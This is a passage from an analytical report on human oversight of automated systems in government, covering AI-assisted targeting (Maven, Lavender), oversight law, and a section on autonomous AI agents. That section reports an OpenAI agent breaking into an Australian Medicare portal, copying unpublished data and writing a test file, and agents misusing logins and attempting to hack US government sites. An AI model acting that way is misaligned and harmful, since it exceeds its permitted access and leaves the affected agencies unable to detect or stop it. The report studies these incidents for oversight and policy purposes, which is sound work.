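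The age of the satellite images may explain less of the mistake than it seems to. The New York Times reported that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. But the school's walls, pitch and play markings were already there in early 2019, seven years before the strike. Unless the images were older than reported or too coarse to show these details, someone looked at a picture of a school and did not recognise it, which newer images alone would not have prevented.

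### From the target list to the launch

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack. The US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Planners put the Revolutionary Guard's navy high on their list. The Minab site still had its old label when it was entered into Maven, which included it among the targets recommended for the first day.

It then passed through reviews by analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. According to The New Indian Express, confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout. Such a series of reviews is less safe than it looks. If five reviewers each had an independent 60% chance of noticing a mistake, about one in 100 would get past all of them. But if all five rely on the same database entry, the fifth is no more likely to notice an error in it than the first.

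Further checks might have brought in independent evidence. US doctrine includes optional target vetting, in which staff test whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for vetting. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

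The other check was a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm, who map the civilians around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to strike it. These reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who also cut the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, had reduced the civilian-harm teams by about 90%, and Centcom's shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials told Bloomberg that this was partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had chosen not to involve the team in planning. They could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. But a specialist mapping the civilians nearby would have had a reason to look for a school, unlike someone who was only checking whether the site was correctly labeled a naval base.

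### Whether the software was to blame

In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that humans were at fault. In their view, the people who compile target lists over many years had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to add it to the database. Software might have caught the error because it can search far more material than they can. Officials also told The New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to have caused the strike, according to Gizmodo.

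In September, officials directly involved in the Pentagon's unreleased investigation described to Bloomberg a series of smaller failures, including heavy reliance on AI, outdated intelligence, compressed planning and the cuts to civilian-harm teams. Work on target lists that had taken hours in past conflicts took several minutes with Maven. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though investigators did not know why. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for identifying its flaws, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

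These accounts mostly answer different questions. The March sources explain where the false label came from, and they are probably right that people created it and failed to correct it. Target data in Syria were sometimes 10 or 20 years old in the mid-2010s, so the problem is older than the military's reliance on Maven. The September sources explain why nobody caught the error in 2026. If staff believed that the software would warn them about old records, the lack of a warning would have reassured them. Psychologists would call the resulting mistake an error of omission, and it can happen even when the software works as its maker promised.

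It is harder to establish whether AI made this strike more likely. Without Maven, planners might have prepared fewer targets and never reached the school. But the school might have been on a shorter list too, because it was labelled as a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Investigators could narrow this down by checking where Maven ranked the site and how many targets Centcom could have prepared by hand.

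Some evidence supports the claim that AI might have caught the mistake. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many or whether any were civilian sites. This suggests that the check was technically feasible, but Maven did not perform it when the staff were relying on the system. A link between the analyst's tool and the target database would have served the same purpose without AI.

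Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of Project Maven, has warned that staff may rely too much on machine outputs and cut short their own review. He also says that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that the military neglected targeting as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people for targeting jobs. If he is right, the skill needed to check Maven's outputs was scarce before Maven could have eroded it.

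### An investigation that stays inside the Pentagon

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours of the strike that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg. But President Trump suggested that Iran had done it, and said in July that he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March and assigned it to a general from outside Centcom. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version in April and Centcom has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. Cooper told Congress in May that the inquiry was "coming to an end", but the Associated Press (2026) found in early July that there was still no final accounting. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff in October that they planned to withhold the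 report until after the November elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing.

On 22 November, after the elections of 3 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian report that draws on The Atlantic, said the US had still not given a cause for the strike. Draft defence bills in the House and the Senate would compel the Pentagon to hand over the report.

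A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, that this failure "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. But only the Pentagon has the Maven records that would show what each reviewer saw.

The most detailed account so far of AI's role comes from anonymous officials who told Bloomberg they were limited in what they could share. Without the report, Congress cannot test that account or judge whether the new function in Maven addresses the real fault. The Pentagon noticed its mistake quickly but has kept the institutions that oversee it from examining how the mistake happened.

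### Review time at 100 and 1,000 targets a day

A hypothetical example shows how the number of targets affects the checks. Suppose 20 reviewers each spend ten hours a day checking targets, or 12,000 minutes a day between them, and one proposed target in 100 is a civilian site. A full check takes 30 minutes and catches 90% of wrong targets. It includes comparing old and new images, searching public sources and looking for notes in other databases. A quick check takes about ten minutes, covers only the file and catches 30%.

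In the last version below, software compares images of all 1,000 sites and flags 50 that seem to have changed, including eight of the ten wrong ones. Reviewers give those 50 the full check and the rest a quick one.

| | 100 targets a day | 1,000 targets a day | 1,000 targets a day, 50 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes available per target | 120 | 12 | 30 for flagged sites, 11 for the rest |
| Wrong targets proposed | 1 | 10 | 10 |
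| Wrong targets caught | 0.9 | 3 | 7.8 |
| Wrong targets approved | 0.1 | 7 | 2.2 |

With ten times as many targets, the staff approve 70 times as many wrong ones, even though the proposals are no less accurate than before. If five specialists have to review each target in turn within 12 minutes, each has less than two and a half minutes. The flagging software removes more than two-thirds of the approved errors, which supports the argument that AI can help with checking as well as planning. But it would remove far fewer if reviewers came to treat the other 950 sites as safe.

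The staff could also take longer. A full check of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or two and a half days for 20 reviewers, and would reduce the approved errors from seven to one. A force planning an attack often has that option, which an air-defence crew never does. Speaking to Bloomberg about Minab, Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, said that rushing to hit planned targets is different from responding to an attack without time to plan, especially when a government starts the operation by choice, NDTV reports.

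Before the attack on Iran, staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days because negotiations had only just collapsed, according to The New Indian Express. Nobody has published the number of reviewers or how long they spent on the Minab site, so it is unclear whether they had enough time. The site had been on file for years, so reviewers could have checked it long before the deadline. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

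### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The best-known claim about review time comes from Israel's war in Gaza. Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call. They described Lavender as a machine-learning system that rated how likely residents of Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said it had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

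According to these officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred people early in the war, found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time, and then approved wide use of its lists. Officers spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

At 20 seconds per name, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If 10% of the names were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people who were not militants. Checking that a target was male would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male relative or policeman mistaken for a fighter. Spending longer on each name would have helped only if officers used the time to examine other evidence.

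The Israeli army denied much of this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that it met the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

Later reporting weakened the broadest part of the denial. The same month, The Guardian described a 2023 talk in which an officer responsible for AI in Israeli signals intelligence explained how machine learning found new suspects by comparing people with known members of Hamas. He said the army had used this method in the 2021 fighting, but that people made the decisions. He spoke before the war began, so the talk does not show how officers checked targets during it.

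In December 2024 The New York Times reported on an order from the first day of the war that let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The army acknowledged that it had changed its rules after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, but said it had acted lawfully. The report and the army's response support what Abraham's sources said about looser limits on civilian deaths. The looser limits also make it harder to say how many deaths resulted from Lavender, since the army could have killed many more civilians under them even if its list of targets had been perfectly accurate.

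The 20-second figure depends on the accounts of six officers. They had direct knowledge and little obvious reason to invent it, but their accounts cannot show how every unit worked. If the system logged when officers opened and approved each name, the army could settle the matter by letting an independent investigator examine the logs.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

In November 2026, Airwars published Shabibi's analysis comparing alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after the US introduced Maven's computer vision there in December 2017. The Intercept ran it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the Intercept article, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row is calculated from them.

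| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Shabibi concludes that no evidence supports the claim that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but he does not claim to have shown that Maven caused the rise. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, which according to the article makes it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role in civilian harm.

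Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the higher number of strikes. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The higher number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for about 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose by roughly six percentage points, from about 9 in 64 to about 31 in 153. With so few strikes, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

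US policy also changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could raise both the number of strikes and the share that harmed civilians, even without AI.

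The number of strikes was already rising before Maven arrived. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, whose records Airwars later took over, counted a record 29 strikes in 2017, compared with 14 a year under President Obama. Maven cannot explain that earlier increase, but it may have contributed to the later one, since its purposes included finding more targets and speeding up attacks. If it did, the deaths from those additional strikes are partly an effect of Maven, and an analysis that adjusted for the number of strikes would wrongly remove them. The loosened rules are different because they were a separate decision that the US could have made without any new software.

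The trend in deaths per strike can also go up or down depending on which years count as "before". Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* cites an earlier Airwars report that covers a longer period. Airwars counted at least 59 civilian deaths in 67 strikes and ground operations under Presidents Bush and Obama, and at least 134 in 276 during Trump's first term. By those counts, deaths per action fell from 0.88 to 0.49. This comparison is no better as a test of Maven, because most of Trump's first year came before Maven and the earlier campaign was much smaller.

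The counts are uncertain. Hiiraan Online notes that Airwars records both strikes the US has declared and alleged strikes it has not acknowledged, so the total can rise without an increase in American attacks. Official figures are also unreliable. After a strike on 1 April 2018, the US military announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child, the only civilian deaths it had acknowledged in Somalia by then, according to The Intercept (2019).

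Maven's early software may have made mistakes. Bot Mutiny cites figures from Katrina Manson's book on the programme showing that the first models detected objects correctly less than 30% of the time in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%. But developers had trained those models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the terrain there was familiar. Maven's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. That could mean staff checked the software's output less carefully there, though he did not describe any particular strike.

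The Somali data are consistent with Maven having either raised or lowered deaths per strike. In Shabibi's data, the minimum number of deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52. This could have happened if the looser rules alone would have raised it to 0.65 and Maven prevented a fifth of those deaths. It could also have happened if the rules made no difference and Maven raised deaths per strike by a third. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, but the US still classifies which strikes used it.

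## Autonomous AI agents that entered government systems

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a series of actions without a person approving each step. In 2026, a private company's agents entered or probed government websites in Australia and the United States while looking up answers to research questions. In the cases discussed earlier, a government had chosen the machine, and someone in that government had the authority to switch it off. No official had asked for these agents, and there is no public evidence that any official noticed them while they were operating.

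An agency that runs its own software can keep the instructions and the logs. When the agent belongs to someone else, the developer has both, and the agency sees only the agent's requests mixed in with all the others its server receives. The agency also has much less power to override the agent, because only the developer, or whoever else is running it, can switch it off. The agency can block connections, fix the security flaw or take the website offline, which may shut out the public too. These measures don't recover data the agent has already copied or stop it from moving on to another agency's site.

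### A Medicare portal in Australia

Services Australia, the successor to the department behind Robodebt, pays welfare benefits and runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Its Medicare portal publishes statistics on medical billing and medicine use. In June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model was researching government spending per person on skin medicines in Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. The model failed to get data from another health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal and got into files that were not public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

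OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The agent also copied unpublished health statistics, which were totals without personal information, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's personal records, and later called the direct effects minor. Still, the test file shows that the agent could write to the server as well as read from it.

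Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The dates below are Australian. Many reports use the US date of the breach, 18 June, and so count 84 days to OpenAI's email instead of 83.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
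| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 1 September | OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, meets the deputy prime minister and does not mention it | 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff open the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the national cyber security centre | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
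| 24 September | The public learns of it | 97 |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations | 144 |

### Whether the agency noticed anything

Nothing published suggests that Services Australia detected the intrusion on its own. In the tabled documents, its response begins with OpenAI's email. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review of the incident, and its *Terms of Reference* state that the review followed a report from OpenAI. Albanese said investigators would also ask why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

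The government released the recommendations but withheld the report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place". Outsiders cannot check his claim, which may be true of other systems but is hard to reconcile with an intrusion that the agency apparently missed for 12 weeks.

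GovTechReview's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reports that an earlier audit by Australia's national auditor, the ANAO, found Services Australia's arrangements for managing significant cyber incidents only "partly effective". According to the ANAO, the agency agreed to all ten recommendations addressed to it. The audit mainly examined whether the agency could keep working after a serious attack, so it is only indirect evidence of whether the agency could notice a quiet one two years later.

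The warning still moved slowly after OpenAI sent it. The company emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, and staff opened the email almost 36 hours later. They then reasonably spent several days confirming the weakness, and started repairs in the meantime. But the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute, the bodies best placed to recognise what had happened, did not learn of it for nine days.

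According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said attackers once took about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected weakness and now take about 10 hours. At that speed, an attacker who found the same weakness on the day of OpenAI's email could have exploited it before anyone at the agency read the warning.

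### How much of the delay a reporting law would remove

The prime minister's office learned of the breach after 92 days. Apparently nobody knew about it for the first 54 days. OpenAI then knew for 29 days without telling the agency, and the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office from within the government. If the law had required OpenAI to report the incident within 48 hours of finding it, and nothing else had changed, the total would have been 65 days, most of which passed before the company had looked.

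OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It began looking into its agents' internet use after some of them hacked Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models, in July. Without that unrelated attack, it might have found the breach much later or not at all. People can't read billions of records, so a developer has to rely on software to find incidents. Even if only one run in a million went wrong, a billion runs would contain a thousand incidents.

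OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary hearing in Sydney that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet in an unexpected way. He said this had allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. The company is also checking tests as far back as November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

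Real-time monitoring addresses the longest part of the delay, so it could matter more than a reporting deadline. But the only evidence that it works is one case, which the company described at a hearing about its failures, and one detection does not show how many incidents the monitoring has missed.

### What Australia plans to require

Australia has so far promised more than it has enacted. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the review's recommendation that the government "consider" mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents. The review also suggested legal protection for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, and a possible criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. Albanese announced a new regulator with the power to impose significant penalties,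 and the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

None of this will affect OpenAI's liability for the Medicare breach. HeadTopics reports that the agent did not break any current law. The federal police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

The government says it will also consider requiring security controls at every stage of a model's development. The agent that entered the portal was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products, so a law that applied only to models on sale would not have covered it.

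The proposed reporting deadline and penalties could together discourage companies from looking for incidents. If the deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, a company can avoid reporting by never checking its records, whereas a thorough search exposes it to penalties. Protection for prompt reports would reduce that problem. So would the proposed offence, if courts treated a failure to monitor as a failure to take reasonable steps. Burke seems to want this, since he said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The government has not yet decided how long companies will have to report or how much protection they will get.

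### Government websites in the United States

On 25 September, two days after Albanese announced the Medicare breach, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had also behaved improperly on US government websites. Former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might accidentally intrude on government systems (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*).

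OpenAI accepted responsibility for two of the cases. One agent retrieved Census Bureau data with a login it should not have used. Other agents copied information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and shared it on another website. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports that the information was public in both cases and that OpenAI had told the agencies "in recent weeks". The company denied that either case was a breach.

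In the third case, on 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to an Education Department website with data on civil rights in schools and made a crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack the site. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, discovered this and told the department on 25 September, 100 days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US and Canadian Government Sites* (2026).

Press reports at first attributed the attempt to OpenAI. Transluce reported a few days later that the tactics resembled earlier OpenAI activity but that it could not confidently attribute them to the company. OpenAI was still investigating, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites*.

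The Education Department said it had found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases. That does not show whether anyone noticed the attempt at the time. If the requests were spread over a whole day, they would have averaged more than two a second. A popular public website may well receive that much ordinary automated traffic, so staff could have seen the requests without having reason to suspect an agent.

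Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, found that AI agents had aggressively probed many other public bodies, including the White House, the Departments of War and Justice, and agencies in five states. They also found a failed attempt to hack Library and Archives Canada, but saw no case in which an agent obtained non-public information.

A small group of researchers could find incidents that no agency had announced because two outside internet services, one of them a Portuguese web archive, happened to have recorded some of the activity. Each agency presumably had fuller logs of its own server. Researchers who work this way can see only the agents that leave traces in such services, so their list is a minimum. They also can't tell for certain who sent an agent without the developer's records, as the Education Department case shows.

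### A British test that reached the live internet

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, found this kind of behaviour first. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs (about 8%) of one of its tests. That rate applies to this test and can't be generalised to all agents.

The institute was far better placed than Services Australia to recognise an action that did not belong, because it was running the test and knew that agents were at work and what they were supposed to do. The test was realistic because the agents could act on the real internet, but this also meant they could affect outsiders, since any system they reached belonged to someone who had not agreed to take part. A sealed copy of the internet would protect outsiders better, but agents might behave differently in it. A state that tests agents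 to protect the public therefore also has to oversee its own testers.

### Who found the agents and who could stop them

| Event | Who found it | Time until the affected body knew | Who could stop the agent | Who did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | 84 days | OpenAI | Nobody in time |
| Census Bureau and SEC | OpenAI | Not published | OpenAI | Nobody in time |
| Education Department | Transluce | 100 days | Whoever ran it, still unconfirmed | Nobody known; the attempt failed |
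| Library and Archives Canada | Transluce | Not published | Whoever ran it, still unconfirmed | Nobody known; the attempt failed |
| UK institute's test | The institute | – | The institute | – |

Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight help explain the pattern. OpenAI had the power to stop its agents in June but did not know what they were doing until the runs were over. The agencies had neither the knowledge nor the power, and only the UK institute had both.

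The affected agencies could have learned of the intrusions from their own logs, from outside researchers or from the developer. In the Australian and US cases, the published evidence points only to researchers and the developer, and neither is obliged to inform the state. Transluce chose what to investigate, and Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that developers decide whether to disclose such incidents. Even a regulator with powers over model providers, as in the European Union, needs some reason to ask about a particular incident.

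Governments also depend on the company to learn afterwards what happened. OpenAI supplied the account of what its agent had been trying to do, and Australian investigators could check it only against what remained on their own server. At the hearing, a member of parliament asked Kwon whether OpenAI had used AI to write its notification email. Kwon said he did not think so but would check. Parliament had no means of its own to establish even this trivial point. Days later Guardian Australia reported that staff had used AI for parts of the email and that people had reviewed the final version, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*.

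### Does disclosure show that the arrangement works?

OpenAI's defenders can make a reasonable case that the system worked. The company searched its own records, found an incident that the victim had missed, and reported it although no law required it to. It offered to brief the agency and share evidence, then apologised and added monitoring. Days after the breach became public, it delayed a new model over safety concerns, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report. If a government responded only with punishment, companies might report fewer incidents.

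OpenAI's disclosure is good evidence that a developer will sometimes report an embarrassing failure, but weaker evidence that a state can rely on being told in time. OpenAI had known about the breach for about three weeks when Altman met Marles on 1 September, and it didn't write to the agency until nine days after that meeting.

CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* quotes Altman's explanation that the company was trying to balance transparency with "gaining a clear understanding". But Services Australia only needed to know where the weakness was to start repairing its portal, and it confirmed the problem within five days of getting the email. Waiting can prevent false alarms, and OpenAI had billions of records to search, but Kwon acknowledged at the hearing that the company had learned it was better to inform people even with partial information.

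Delaying a model is a stronger safeguard than an apology because it can prevent future incidents. But the delay did not help the agencies that OpenAI's agents had already entered. The company alone decided when to delay the model and will decide when the danger has passed. A government that thought OpenAI had acted too late, or was about to resume too soon, would have needed separate legal powers to intervene.

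The number of incidents a company discloses is also a poor guide to how safe its agents are. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the hearing that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian websites. This result is reassuring if the search was good, but nobody outside the company has published a check of it. CNN reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed breach attempts by their own agents elsewhere. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have well-behaved agents or may not have looked for incidents. Niu faced the same difficulty with countries that had few recorded AI failures.

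A government can depend less on developers' disclosures by measuring how many AI agents its own agencies notice. For example, Australia's cyber security agency could send harmless test agents to government websites without warning the staff. If it sent 50 and staff noticed five within a day, ministers would know that the agencies were missing about nine in ten. Repeating the test each year would show whether spending on better monitoring was making a difference. Such tests would need strict limits and, as the British case shows, someone to monitor the test agents.

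## What the law requires of human oversight

When a government runs a system itself, the law can specify in advance who must be able to override it, what that person must know, and what happens if they can't do the job. European law does this mainly through individual rights and product rules. The US federal government relies mostly on instructions to its own agencies, and a president can change those instructions without Congress.

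### Decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Governments usually rely on an authorising law, which only has to contain "suitable measures" to protect people. The Dutch implementing act, for example, lets public bodies fully automate decisions when a legal duty or public task makes this necessary, provided they don't use profiling.

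Guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, rather than Article 22 itself, describe the human involvement that would take a decision outside the article. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, and a "token gesture" does not count. If the reviewer falls short, the decision still legally counts as automated and is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The data protection authority can then order the agency to stop. It can also fine private companies, but each member state decides whether the authority can fine public bodies. In 2021 the Dutch authority used other articles of the regulation to fine the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful use of nationality data in the childcare allowance.

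Article 22 applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated, which gives agencies a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. If an EU country had run Robodebt, the woman with the false debt of A$5,200 could have invoked Article 22 against a fully automated demand. But if a clerk had clicked "approve" first, the agency could have argued that the article did not apply. Ruschemeier and Hondrich, cited by Spatola, argue that the legal line between automated and human decisions is too simple, because automation bias also affects decisions that a human formally makes.

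In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that the lenders made the decisions. Without this ruling, the applicant would have had nobody to question, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

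The case concerned private firms, but the reasoning also fits a benefits office that refuses claims because of a fraud score. The ruling's effect will depend on how courts decide whether staff draw strongly on a score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was poor. The rate at which staff follow a score can therefore become legal evidence, although the rate can be the same whether the tool is accurate or staff are afraid to disagree with it. An agency could also protect itself by encouraging staff to record more disagreements, whether or not they caught more errors.

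This wording may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 from a right into a list of conditions under which an organisation may decide by software alone. Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, passed an act in 2025 that allows most such decisions as long as people can contest them and get a human to intervene.

### What the AI Act will require of reviewers

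The EU's AI Act of 2024 describes the reviewer in more detail. Article 14 obliges the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 obliges the deployer, such as a benefits agency, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. The provider must enable these people, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

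- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output in any particular case;
- halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

This comes close to the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. But neither article sets a minimum time per case or requires the agency to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. An agency could train its staff, warn them about automation bias and give them 15 seconds per decision. To object, a regulator would have to argue that this was not effective oversight or adequate support. The experiments described earlier give little reason to think that a warning alone would help.

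The Act is strictest about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers who consider two checks disproportionate can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are the most likely to use these systems.

None of these duties applies yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the high-risk obligations, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Stand-alone systems in fields such as migration, education and access to essential services now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The National Law Review adds that the first date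 also covers law enforcement and is 16 months later than planned. Under the 2024 text, public authorities have until August 2030 to bring many systems already in use into compliance.

A breach of either article can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. As under the GDPR, each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined. A person affected by a decision can demand an explanation of the AI's role in it. However, the Act does not cancel a decision just because an untrained official approved it, so the person would have to challenge it under national law.

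The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to targeting software such as Maven. It also isn't meant to cover software that merely carries out rules written entirely by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging formula or much of the Dutch software that Bovens and Zouridis studied. Article 22 of the GDPR does not exclude such software, because it depends on whether a human took part in the decision, not on how sophisticated the software is.

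### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

Agencies increasingly build their tools on general-purpose models, such as the language models behind commercial assistants. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on the companies that provide these models. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and require a company to reduce a serious risk that affects the EU as a whole. If necessary, it can restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal from the EU market. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus expanded the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

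These powers apply to the product and do not let the Commission intervene in a particular benefit decision. The Commission would probably hesitate to order a model withdrawn, because every agency that relied on it would lose it at once, including those using it without trouble. The powers also probably would not cover an unreleased model like the one that entered Australia's Medicare portal, because the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

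### High-impact uses in the US government

The main rules for civilian agencies in the United States are in M-25-21, a memorandum that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It calls a use of AI "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. For such uses, agencies must:

- test the system and assess its likely impact before using it;
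- monitor it afterwards;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight "suitable" for the use and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

The memorandum specifies less than the AI Act about what an overseer must know, but its sanction is more direct, because an agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet these requirements. The deadline for complying passed in April 2026. The agency judges its own compliance, which is a weakness. Its chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system, with a written justification and a report to OMB, if complying would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical work.

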